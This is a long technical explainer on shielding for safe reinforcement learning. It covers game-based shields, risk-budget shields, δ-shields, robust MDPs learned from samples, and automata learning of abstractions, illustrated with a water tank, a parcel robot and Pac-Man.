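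The hot-water tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inflow valve is open, and nothing flows in when it is closed. The specification includes the three-second rule for the valve and also requires that the tank never overflow or run dry. The automaton accepts exactly the changes in level that these ranges allow, regardless of how the flow varies within them.

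The method determines what the controller may do by taking the product of this automaton with the specification automaton and treating it as a game. The environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the valve setting. The controller loses if the specification is violated. It wins if the environment produces an observation that the abstraction rules out, since the controller only has to handle environments that fit the abstraction. After merging all lost positions into one state and all won positions into another, the game has 602 states.

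Solving the game means finding the positions from which the controller can ensure it never loses, whatever the environment does. An action is permissible if it leads to such a position for every possible next observation. Under the solution, a valve that has opened because the water is low must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, and it may not open above 93 litres.

One can check both numbers by hand. An open valve stays open for three seconds and can raise the level by 2 litres a second, so from 93 the level reaches at most 99, while from 94 it could reach 100. A closed valve stays closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 1 litre a second, so from 4 the level can fall to 1, while from 3 the tank could run dry. The controller has to plan three seconds ahead because by the time the level reaches 99, it's too late to undo an opening.

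The game forbids an action even if it would take bad luck for the action to cause an accident. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a position in which closing the valve might be safe, if nobody draws water for a moment, but could also make it impossible to keep the tank from running dry. They prove that every prohibition is necessary in the sense that, for each forbidden action, there is some MDP, consistent with the automaton and everything observed so far, in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent does afterwards. The real tank may be less dangerous than this MDP. If its inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 would be harmless, but a controller based on the wider range would still forbid it.

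### Certifying impossibility, but not a 5% limit

If the controller can win from the initial position, a violation is impossible as long as the environment fits the automaton. The minimal risk is 0, and the controller meets every threshold p. This is true whatever the transition probabilities are, even if they are unknown, change with the season or depend on the past. The designer only has to get the set of possible transitions right. If the pump sometimes delivered 3 litres per second, for example, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102, and the certificate would be invalid.

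This method cannot handle a risk limit of 5%. The original parcel robot has a minimal risk of 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is within the limit. But its automaton records that either action in the corridor may lead to the ledge and that either action on the ledge may lead to the pit, so the robot loses the game from its starting position and no action there is permissible. If the robot could also wait in the corridor, waiting would be the only permissible action, and it would never deliver anything. Losing the game also doesn't prove that the risk exceeds 5%, because the automaton would be the same if a careful step on the ledge led to the pit once in a million times.

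In a robust MDP, dropping the probabilities means giving every possible transition the interval from 0 to 1. The adversary can then make any possible next state certain, so the worst-case minimal risk is always either 0 or 1. Certifying a threshold between 0 and 1 requires narrower intervals. For the parcel robot, it would be enough to have exact probabilities in the corridor and a fall probability of at most 0.21 for a careful step on the ledge, since the worst-case risk would then be just under 0.05.

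## Using the abstract model to restrict an agent's actions

A shield restricts an agent's actions while it learns, so that its risk stays within the threshold p even when it experiments. The agent needs the full state to learn which behaviour earns reward, but the shield needs only the abstract model. For the parcel robot, a shield that tracks only the robot's position can limit the risk of a fall, while the agent learns that a trip to the dock earns reward only if it has a parcel.

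### One step of a shielded agent

The same sequence repeats at every step, during learning and afterwards:

1. The controller observes the full state s and looks up its block α(s).
2. The specification automaton reads the label of s and moves to its next state.
3. The shield looks up the choices it allows for this block and this automaton state. Some shields also use a memory of their own.
4. The agent picks one of these choices, and may use every detail of s to do so.
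5. The environment produces a reward and the next state, and the agent learns from them.

In the corridor, the robot has the same allowed actions whether or not it is carrying a load, but the agent can learn to choose differently in the two cases.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement pre-shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In post-shielding, the agent first proposes an action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing learning algorithm, but the algorithm must then credit the reward to the action the agent took, not the one it proposed. Pre-shielding needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, such as a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. As long as the shield's rules don't change over time, the shield and the environment together form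 another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges with the shield.

### Limits on single actions

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues forbids every action that could make a violation unavoidable, however unlikely that is. The shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) accepts some risk. For each action, it computes the risk of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible, and it blocks the action if this risk exceeds a limit. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the safest one. Rieder and colleagues describe the result as a probabilistic safety guarantee.

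However, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that can choose between a safe action A and an action B that causes an accident with probability 0.1. Suppose the specification allows a risk of 0.1 within four steps. Action B passes the test every time, because the test calculates the risk as if the agent will choose A from then on. An agent that always chooses B has a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, over the four steps.

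The same thing happens to the parcel robot at p = 0.075. Going fast in the corridor and being careful afterwards has a risk of 1/14, or about 0.071, so the rule allows it. On the ledge both actions exceed the limit, which leaves only "careful". But a careful robot usually returns to the corridor, where it may go fast again. If it goes fast every time, its risk is about 0.079, which is above the limit.

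Nils Jansen and colleagues introduced the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines it as allowing an action if δ times the action's risk is at most the state's minimal risk. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The robot may then go fast everywhere, since 0.071 is less than twice 0.048 and 0.4 is less than twice 0.238. Because the rule doesn't use the threshold p, the robot's risk can reach 0.12 even if the specification allows only 0.1.

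Heck and colleagues prove that for any δ and any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield allows a series of choices that no safe policy would make. There is also one in which it blocks a choice even though every policy that fits the agent's choices so far is safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that the approach of Jansen and colleagues can violate safety in practice.

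For a particular model, an engineer can still compute the maximum risk under the shield and adjust δ. With δ = 0.6, the shield blocks "fast" on the ledge but not in the corridor, and the robot's risk is at most 0.079. This is within the limit p = 0.1 but leaves about a fifth of the permitted risk unused.

### Carrying a risk budget

The shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proposed in 2025 gives the agent a budget, which is the risk it may still take from the current state onwards. The budget starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses an action or a random mixture of actions, and it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. If the current state is s, the current budget is y, the mixture takes action a with probability μ(a) and the next state t gets the budget v(t), two conditions must hold:

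- Σ_a μ(a) Σ_t P(s, a, t) v(t) ≤ y, so the expected next budget is no larger than the current one;
- v(t) ≥ β(t) for every t, where β is an inductive bound on minimal risk.

The second condition prevents the agent from assigning a state a budget that it can't stay within. For example, a budget of 0.1 for the ledge would be too low, because even a careful robot there has a risk of 0.238. This floor on budgets also ensures that the agent always has an allowed choice. Because β is inductive, whenever y is at least β(s), there is an action whose expected next value is at most β(s). The agent can take that action and give every next state exactly its bound.

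For the robot at p = 0.1, let β be the exact minimal risk, which is 1/21 in the corridor, 5/21 on the ledge, 0 at the dock and 1 in the pit. If the robot goes fast in the corridor, it reaches the ledge with probability 0.3 and the dock with probability 0.7. The minimal risk at the dock is 0, so the whole budget can go to the ledge, which can get at most 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3.

On the ledge, going fast costs 0.4, which is more than 1/3, so the robot can't do it with certainty. Being careful costs at least 5/21, the minimal risk there. If the robot goes fast with probability q and is otherwise careful, the first condition becomes

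0.4q + (5/21)(1 − q) ≤ 1/3,

which gives q ≤ 10/17, or about 0.59. The robot also has other ways to spend the same budget:

| Position | Budget | Choice | Budgets for the next position | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | fast | ledge 1/3, dock 0 | one of the two ledge choices below |
| Corridor | 0.1 | careful | corridor 0.12, ledge 0.4, dock 0 | any behaviour |
| Ledge | 1/3 | fast with probability 10/17, otherwise careful | corridor 1/21, dock 0, pit 1 | careful forever |
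| Ledge | 1/3 | careful | corridor 1/6, pit 1 | any behaviour |

After a careful first step, the robot can therefore take any action, because its new budgets of 0.12 in the corridor and 0.4 on the ledge equal the maximal risks there. A budget can also rise, although its average over the possible next states can't. For example, a budget of 0.1 rises to 1/3 if the robot reaches the ledge and falls to 0 if it reaches the dock.

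This is also why the risk never exceeds p. If we freeze the budget at the first violation, its expected value after n steps is at most p. The budget is never negative, and it is 1 after a violation because β is 1 on unsafe states. The probability of a violation within n steps is therefore at most the expected budget, and hence at most p. Since this holds for every n, it also holds for an unlimited run.

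At p = 0.075, the budget stops the robot from repeatedly going fast. A fast step leaves a budget of 0.25 at the ledge. If the robot is careful there and survives, it returns to the corridor with at most (0.25 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.0625. Another fast step would need at least 0.071, so the robot can't choose it with probability 1.

### What the agent has to learn

The agent now learns a policy that depends on both the state and the budget, and it must learn how to divide the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this adds states and actions and may slow learning. But they also prove that some memoryless, deterministic policy is optimal in the shielded model, where the budget provides the memory that safe policies may need.

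The agent never needs to mix more than two original actions, and the software relies on this. The agent's neural network outputs a preferred action and a fallback. If the preferred action fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the fallback fits, the software mixes in as much of the preferred action as the budget allows. On the ledge, with "fast" as the preferred action and "careful" as the fallback, this gives the probability of 10/17. If neither action fits, the software averages the mixtures that fit.

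If the shield uses the exact minimal risks, the best policy under it earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it. With a looser bound, it may earn less. The values 0.07 in the corridor, 0.35 on the ledge, 0 at the dock and 1 in the pit also form an inductive bound for the robot. If the shield uses them at p = 0.1, it must assign the ledge a risk of at least 0.35, so a fast step in the corridor carries a risk of at least 0.105. The robot may then go fast there with probability at most 6/7, although it could safely do so every time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the loss of reward shrinks to zero as the bound approaches the true minimal risk, if some policy has a risk strictly below p.

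### The experiments of 2025

The paper combines the shield with PPO and tests it on six small environments:

| Environment | States | Permitted risk | Steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Bombs on a 9 × 9 grid | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Bombs on a 15 × 15 grid | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge over lava, first version | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
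| Bridge over lava, second version | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 without coins | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

Unlike in the other tasks, chance plays no part in the streaming task's safety rule. The agent may fill its buffer quickly at most 20 times in 40 steps, and it alone decides how often to do so. In the grid and bridge environments, the agent's moves go in the wrong direction with probability 0.1 or 0.04, so a route beside a bomb or the lava is risky even for a careful agent.

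Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare their method with ordinary PPO and with two methods that learn to respect a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian penalises violations and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the constraint into each policy update. In the paper's learning curves, the shielded agent stayed within the permitted risk throughout training in every environment, and its reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1 in the grid and bridge environments. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good reward in every environment.

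The shield slowed learning most on the bridge tasks. Ordinary PPO immediately found the shortest route, which goes straight up and is too dangerous. The shielded agent had to find a route across the bridge in one version and around the lava in the other.

The shielded agent had an advantage in this comparison because it started with the exact transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, whereas PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn from experience which behaviour was dangerous. Part of the difference in the curves therefore comes from the model, not from how the agent divides its budget.

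### Safety and reward on a quotient

The 2025 theorems apply to a fully known MDP. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved guarantees for the original model when the shield is built on a quotient. The agent now assigns budgets to pairs of a block and an automaton state. The shield requires an inductive bound β on the product of the quotient and the specification automaton, and the initial value β₀ must be at most p.

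For any safety abstraction with finitely many blocks, the safety theorem guarantees that the agent always has an allowed choice. It also guarantees that every policy that follows the shield's rules violates the specification with probability at most p, even if the policy uses every detail of the original state. The proof works because merged states have the same probability of entering each block, so the expected next budget is the same for all of them. For example, a robot can't raise its average budget by going fast only when it has a parcel.

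The theorem about reward needs β₀ to be strictly below p and also needs each abstract history that can occur to come from only one original history. If the total reward of every run lies between −B and B, the best policy under the shield then earns at most 2Bε less than the best safe policy, where

ε = e / (e + p − β₀),

and e is the largest difference between β and the exact minimal risk. Take a robot without parcels, so that the four-state model leaves nothing out, and let the only reward be 1 for reaching the dock. With the bound of 0.05 in the corridor and 0.25 on the ledge, e is about 0.012, and at p = 0.1 the guaranteed loss is at most 0.38. That says little. If value iteration reduces e to 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.004.

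A coin flip shows why the theorem needs the condition on histories. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin flip and then chooses between a bold action with a risk of 0.15 and a cautious one with a risk of 0.05. The state records the result, but the abstraction omits it because it doesn't affect the risks. The reward is 1 if the agent takes the bold action after heads, and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.1, the best safe policy takes the bold action after heads and the cautious one after tails. Its risk is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.1, and its expected reward is 0.5.

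The shield doesn't allow this policy. Heads and tails lie in the same block, so both get the same budget, which can't exceed 0.1. With that budget, the agent may be bold with probability at most 1/2. After tails it has unused budget but can't transfer it to heads. It can earn at most 0.25, by being bold half the time after heads and never after tails, and its risk is then only 0.075. Drawing the budget at random wouldn't help, because the agent would have to draw it before the coin landed.

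The shield forbids the better policy because the policy's risk cannot be determined from the quotient. If the coin landed heads with probability 0.9, the same policy would have a risk of 0.14, but the quotient would be unchanged. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues explain more generally that, without further knowledge of the original model, it may be impossible to certify that the best safe policy is safe.

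The parcel robot has the same problem. If it is always careful in the corridor and goes fast on the ledge only when carrying a parcel, its risk is 0.064, which is safe at p = 0.07. But whenever the robot might reach the ledge, the shield must allow for the case where it is carrying a parcel, and going fast there takes a budget of 0.4. From 0.07, a careful step leaves at most (0.07 − 0.1 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.06 for the corridor, and the next careful step leaves at most 0.04, which is below the floor of 1/21. The shield allows this policy only if p is at least 0.08, the risk of a robot that is always carrying a parcel when it reaches the ledge.

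Pac-Man meets the condition even though its abstraction drops a huge number of coin arrangements. Every position starts with a coin, so Pac-Man's route so far determines which coins are left. Dropping information therefore doesn't reduce reward if the agent can reconstruct that information from its visible history. In the coin-flip example, an engineer can avoid losing reward by putting heads and tails in separate blocks, but then needs to know the probability of each.

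### Shields without budgets

Most shields receive the history and the agent's proposed choice, and either allow the choice or replace it, without requiring the agent to divide a budget. Heck and colleagues want such a shield to make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. If the threshold is 0, a shield that allows only actions of risk 0 meets both requirements. They prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP for which no shield can meet both.

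For a threshold of 0.5, the proof is as follows. From the initial state, the agent moves to s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each. In either state, it can choose between an action that avoids the accident and a dangerous action that makes it certain. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the two states is safe, since its risk is 0.5, but a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 1. Suppose the agent reaches s₁ and proposes the dangerous action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the dangerous action only in s₁. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the dangerous action in s₂, and then it interferes with the safe policy that takes the dangerous action only in s₂.

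The acceptable risk in s₁ depends on what the agent would have done in s₂, but a single run visits only one of them. The agent therefore divides a risk budget between the two states while it is still in the initial state. It can assign 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, the reverse, or any other pair with an average of at most 0.5. Each safe policy fits the division that gives every state the policy's own risk from that state. No division allows the agent to take the dangerous action with probability 1 in both states.

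The budget shield doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it solves a different problem, in which the agent must commit to budgets before it knows which branch it will enter. To use this shield with an existing policy that outputs only actions, an engineer also needs a way to supply the budgets. The original difficulty returns in another form in the coin flip, because the agent can't commit different budgets to two branches that share a block.

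Without commitments, a shield has to assume something about the branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible there. It never interferes with a safe policy, but in the five-state example it allows the dangerous action in both states. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour. It makes every policy safe but allows neither dangerous action, even though one of them would be acceptable.

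Another solution is to fix the division of risk in advance. A shield for the five-state example could allow the dangerous action with probability at most r in s₁ and at most 1 − r in s₂. Every policy the shield allows is then safe, and it can't allow any others without losing this guarantee. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated and prove that one always exists, but there are usually many, and each allows different policies.

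They therefore build shields from an agent's recorded behaviour. The procedure starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through the recorded choices and adds each one if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows still meets the threshold. It can also run while the agent is learning, if it updates the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield at every step, an agent in the five-state example could get approval for the dangerous action whichever state it reached, and its risk would again be 1.

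Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four models. The following results are for a threshold of 0.2 and an agent that optimises its reward without regard for safety. Each cell gives the agent's risk and the share of its choices that the shield allowed:

| Model | Risk without a shield | Safest actions only | δ-shield | Built from recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 97% |
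| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.097; 91% |
| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone delivery, larger grid | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

The δ-shield in the table is an additive version. The original uses ratios and would allow only actions of risk 0 here, because the minimal risk at the start is 0 in all four models. The additive version blocked nothing in two models and so exceeded the limit. On the larger drone grid, it stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the constructed shield, but its definition does not guarantee this.

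Using the history often mattered for the constructed shields. On the smaller drone grid, a version that ignored it allowed only 24% of the agent's choices, compared with 66% for the version in the table. The software processed at least 700 queries a second and used less than 500 megabytes of additional memory. These shields are for cases where the full MDP is known. Heck and colleagues leave using a quotient instead for future work and say that its relationship to the model will need careful treatment.

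### Errors in the model

Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are relative to its model. If the model leaves out something that affects safety, the shield can't protect the agent from it. For example, if an engineer uses the four-state model to build a budget shield for the laden variant of the robot, then at p = 0.05 the shield accepts a robot that is always careful, although the robot's real risk is 0.059.

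Observation errors can have the same effect. The shield looks up its rules by block, so if a faulty sensor reports that the robot is in the corridor when it is on the ledge, the shield applies the corridor's rules.

An overestimating abstraction protects against errors of a known size. The 2026 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also works for robust MDPs, where it requires the expected next budget to stay within the current one for every distribution the adversary could choose. If the fall probability of a careful step on the ledge lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the floors rise to 3/43 in the corridor and 15/43 on the ledge. At p = 0.1, a fast step in the corridor requires an expected next budget of at least 0.3 × 15/43, or about 0.105, so the robot may go fast there with probability at most 13/15. With the exact four-state model of the original robot, the robot could always go fast there.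 The extra caution keeps a laden robot safe as long as its true fall probability lies within the interval.

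## Learning the abstract model from data

An engineer who wants to shield a real robot rarely knows the exact transition probabilities, such as the 0.2 probability that a careful step on the ledge leads to a fall. More often, the engineer has a simulator or a record of earlier runs, and must use it to learn both the transition probabilities between blocks and the map α that defines the blocks. If α is right, standard statistics can bound the probabilities with any confidence the engineer chooses. Learning α is harder, and the methods for doing so have weaker guarantees.

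### Estimating the probabilities

Suppose first that α is a safety abstraction. For each block and action, the engineer draws N samples of the next block and counts how often each one occurs. The simplest model uses these frequencies as the true probabilities, but they can easily be too low. If the original parcel robot takes 100 careful steps on the ledge, the probability that it falls 15 times or fewer is about 13%. A model with a fall probability of 0.15 and otherwise correct numbers has a minimal risk of 0.036 in the corridor, while the true minimal risk is 0.048. At p = 0.04, the engineer would therefore wrongly conclude that a safe policy exists.

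In their paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition probability, using a method from 1934 that needs no approximation. The upper end is the transition probability at which a count no higher than the observed one would occur with probability τ/2. The lower end is defined the same way for counts at least as high as the observed one. The interval therefore misses the true transition probability with probability at most τ.

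The upper end has a simple formula for a transition that never occurs in the sample. If its true probability is u, then N samples all miss it with probability (1 − u)^N. Setting this equal to τ/2 gives

u = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

With N = 1,000 and τ/2 = 0.0001, u is about 0.0092, so the fall probability could still be almost 1% even if none of the 1,000 samples includes a fall.

All the intervals have to be right at once. If each interval is wrong with probability at most τ, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one of ψ intervals is wrong is at most ψτ, even if the errors are correlated. The robot's four-state quotient has at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 transitions, and the eight-state original has at most 8 × 8 × 2 = 128. With τ = 0.0002, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most 0.0064 for the quotient and 0.0256 for the original.

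Merging mainly reduces the number of samples needed, because every state-action pair needs its own samples. The robot has 16 such pairs before merging and 8 after. In the smaller Pac-Man maze, taking 20,000 samples per pair requires 92 million samples for each action across the 4,624 abstract states, and sampling every coin arrangement as well would be infeasible. Merging has less effect on the width of the intervals, which depends only weakly on τ. For an overall confidence of 95%, the upper end for an unseen transition after 1,000 samples is 0.007 with 32 intervals and 0.022 with 100 million.

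The intervals define a robust MDP that contains the true quotient with probability at least 1 − ψτ. A shield for this robust MDP keeps the real agent's risk within p with the same confidence. For the original parcel robot, the upper bound on minimal risk in the corridor falls as follows, if the engineer knows which transitions are possible, the observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities, and τ is 0.0002:

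| Samples for each block and action | Upper bound on minimal risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.265 |
| 1,000 | 0.092 |
| 20,000 | 0.056 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.048 |

At p = 0.1, 100 samples are too few to build a shield. With 1,000 samples, a shield exists but leaves the robot little freedom, because the safest policy may already use up most of the budget.

With 95% confidence and a threshold of p = 0.01, there is a 5% chance that the sample is misleading, in which case the shield guarantees nothing. Otherwise, the probability of a violation during a run is at most 0.01. The total probability of a violation, counting both the sampling and the run, is therefore at most 0.06. To bring this total near 0.01, an engineer has to make the chance of a misleading sample, τ, much smaller than 0.05. This takes few extra samples because the required sample size depends only weakly on τ.

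The data must also be collected safely. A thousand fast steps on the ledge would cause about 400 falls, so nobody would collect this data with a real robot. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume access to a simulator, and point out that a simulator of the quotient is enough.

### Transitions that never appear

An upper end as small as 0.0092 can make the model useless. The robot stayed at the dock in all 1,000 samples taken there, but the interval for moving from the dock to the pit still runs from 0 to 0.0092. The adversary can therefore treat the dock like the leaky charging pad, which makes the worst-case risk 1 over an unlimited run. More samples don't help, because the upper end never reaches zero.

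Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer two solutions. If the engineer knows the graph of the model, that is, which transitions are possible, only those transitions need intervals. Otherwise, the engineer may know a minimum probability p_min that every existing transition has. If the lower bounds for all the observed next blocks add up to more than 1 − p_min, another transition would push the total probability above 1, so the engineer can rule it out within the confidence already budgeted.

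If the robot's smallest transition probability is known to be 0.1, fewer than 100 samples are enough to rule out an unseen transition at the dock. The corridor takes far more. A careful step there has three possible outcomes, and the uncertainty about each widens the gap between 1 and the sum of their lower bounds. After 1,000 samples with frequencies of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the lower bounds add up to only about 0.85, so an unseen transition of probability 0.1 is still possible. Ruling it out takes more than 2,000 samples.

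Both remedies rely on knowledge that the samples don't contain. Setting p_min to 0.01 assumes that no accident has a probability of one in a thousand per step, and rare accidents are often the ones safety engineers worry about. Assuming a known graph is safer when the designer can derive it from the program or the physics.

### Experiments with sampled models

In their 2026 experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used media streaming, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, each in two variants. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and set the overall confidence to 95%. They compared four shields: one with the exact probabilities, one that treats observed frequencies as exact, and two based on intervals, one with a known graph and the other with a known p_min. They trained each agent with three random seeds and measured safety on 15 evaluation episodes.

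The interval shields stayed within the permitted risk wherever they could be built. They earned less reward with few samples, but their reward approached that of the shield with exact probabilities as the number of samples increased. They could not be built from small samples in slippery Pac-Man because the worst-case minimal risk exceeded the threshold. The shields based on point estimates often earned a good reward but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

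The measurements are stronger evidence against point estimates than for intervals, so confidence in the interval shields has to rest on the proof. Four of the six tasks are lenient tests because they permit a violation in half of all episodes. The strictest task permits a risk of 0.01 that an agent who steps on a bomb fails to reach a medic in time. If each of the three seeds contributed 15 episodes, a policy with a risk of 0.02 would still complete all 45 without a violation about 40% of the time.

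The paper also bounds how much reward the agent loses because the shield comes from a learned model. The bound requires the same condition on histories as the known-model theorem, and without discounting it depends on the largest expected time until a run is decided either way. For a four-state robot without parcels, that time is 2.6 steps with exact probabilities. The paper gives a general formula for when this time is unknown, but its value grows exponentially with the number of states and is at least 800 million steps for the same robot. That makes the bound useless unless the intervals are extremely narrow, so an engineer would have to estimate the time for the specific model.

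According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the only earlier shield that works with robust MDPs is a 2025 method by Robert Reed and Morteza Lahijanian. It starts with a few permitted actions per state and gradually adds more. The method is sound but more restrictive than necessary.

### Samples from a wrongly merged block

All of this assumes that α is correct. The experiments don't test an incorrect α, because the variables they drop are irrelevant to safety.

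Suppose the engineer merges the two ledge states of the laden variant, where a careful step has a fall probability of 0.2 in one state and 0.3 in the other, and half the samples come from laden robots. The frequency of falls then tends to 0.25. After 20,000 samples, the interval runs from about 0.239 to 0.262, which excludes both true values, and more data would only narrow it around 0.25.

The limit also depends on how the engineer collected the data. If the simulator always places an unladen robot on the ledge, the estimate tends to 0.2. It tends to 0.23 in records of robots that reached the ledge in their first step, and to 0.28 in records of robots that reached it after five steps in the corridor. Each estimate is correct for its own mixture, but the robot that the shield later protects may have a different mixture. At p = 0.06, a shield built from enough evenly mixed samples accepts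 a robot that is always careful, even if it starts with a parcel and has a real risk of 0.070. The stated 95% confidence doesn't cover this error, because it refers to a quotient that doesn't exist.

If the records include the parcel, the engineer can check the merge. With 500 careful steps of each kind, fall frequencies of 0.2 and 0.3 differ by nearly four standard errors, which would very rarely happen by chance. The engineer can then split the block, or keep it and give the adversary a range that covers the intervals of both robots. The check is harder when the abstraction drops many variables. Nobody can compare all 2^28 coin arrangements in Pac-Man, and comparing one variable at a time can miss two variables that matter only in combination.

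For this reason, a person usually still chooses α. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that computes shields for learning agents. Its first step derives an abstraction by keeping only the state features relevant to the specification, and this step relies on knowledge of the environment.

### Learning the blocks from traces

Automata learning estimates the abstract states from recorded runs. It treats two histories as the same state if what follows them looks the same, which applies the idea behind bisimulation to data.

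Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, do this while an agent is learning. Their method starts without a model and with a shield that allows everything, and then repeats three steps:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield, and the software records the observations and actions.
2. An algorithm called IOAlergia learns an MDP from all the records so far.
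3. The software computes a new shield from this MDP.

IOAlergia first arranges the records in a tree. Each node represents one history of observations and actions, and each edge is labeled with the number of records that follow it. The algorithm then compares nodes and merges two if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their futures. A node that matches no other becomes a separate state. Finally, the algorithm turns the counts into probabilities.

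Learning the abstract model requires less manual work than before, but someone must still supply a function that extracts the safety-relevant observation from each state. In the experiments, this function returned the terrain under the agent and the directions of any adjacent pits, but not the coordinates. The algorithm can distinguish histories that end in the same observation, so it can recover some of the information the function leaves out.

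How much the learning algorithm recovers depends on the data. Suppose the function outputs only the position of the laden robot, and the robot is always careful. Histories with one and with five steps in the corridor should then be separate states, because their fall probabilities on the ledge differ. But only one run in 160 first reaches the ledge on its fifth step, so a standard test at the 5% level would need more than 40,000 runs to have an even chance of detecting the difference. With fewer runs, the algorithm would probably merge the two into a state with a mixture of their fall probabilities. No finite model would be exact here, because each further step in the corridor slightly raises the chance that the robot has a parcel. This problem would go away if the function also output whether the robot has a parcel.

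Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 slippery gridworlds, in three layouts and eight sizes, with 30 repetitions each. The results were mixed:

- In the zigzag layout, the shield made no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still didn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.
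- In the layout with slippery shortcuts, the shield made hardly any difference at any size.
- In the layout with walls, it helped only in the larger grids.

In the largest zigzag grid, the number of falls still varied widely between repetitions at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned MDPs lacked safety-relevant information.

The shield also needs a rule for untried actions. During training, it treats them as leaving the state unchanged, so the agent can explore but will have some accidents. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that an untried action leads directly to a safety violation. This is cautious about missing data but doesn't help if the algorithm has merged two states that differ.

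Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn an automaton without probabilities. They assume that the environment's moves are visible and that the agent's and environment's moves together determine the outcome. In the water tank, for example, the software receives measurements of how much water flowed in and out. Under these assumptions, one difference in outcome after the same moves is enough to separate two histories. Suppose a strong gust topples any robot on the ledge and a moderate gust topples only one carrying a parcel. If the records show the gusts and when the robot picks up a parcel, one fall with a parcel and one survival without one, both in moderate gusts, prove that the two states differ. The probabilistic test needs hundreds of visits to reach the same conclusion.

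The underlying algorithm, RPNI, merges histories unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is little data, so it merges too much and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore add the condition that two states may merge only if the data contain the same sufficiently long sequence of events after both. Untried actions count as safe.

Their safety theorem states that no violation can occur if the learned automaton reproduces everything the real system can do. They argue that training eventually achieves this for the actions the shield permits, if the agent keeps trying all of them and the episodes are long enough. The theorem gives no number of episodes after which the agent is safe, and no probability that it is safe earlier.

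In tests on seven benchmarks, the method always reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour. In a car-racing game, the number was 77% lower than without a shield. On a grid with two robots, it fell only from about 7,000 to 5,600, and the best controllers from training were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues attribute this to the shield mistakenly blocking useful exploration. In a taxi task, the shield raised the best controllers' share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%.

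*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent successor to this line of work.

### Neural latent models

Automata learning needs a small set of possible observations. When the observations are camera images or vectors of joint angles, researchers instead train a neural network to compute the abstract state. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use an autoencoder, in which one network compresses each state to a few bits and another reconstructs the state from them. The bit patterns are the abstract states, or latent states. Training also produces the transition probabilities between latent states and a simplified version of an existing policy that runs on them. The method reserves a few bits for the label, so the network can't merge a safe state with an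 unsafe one.

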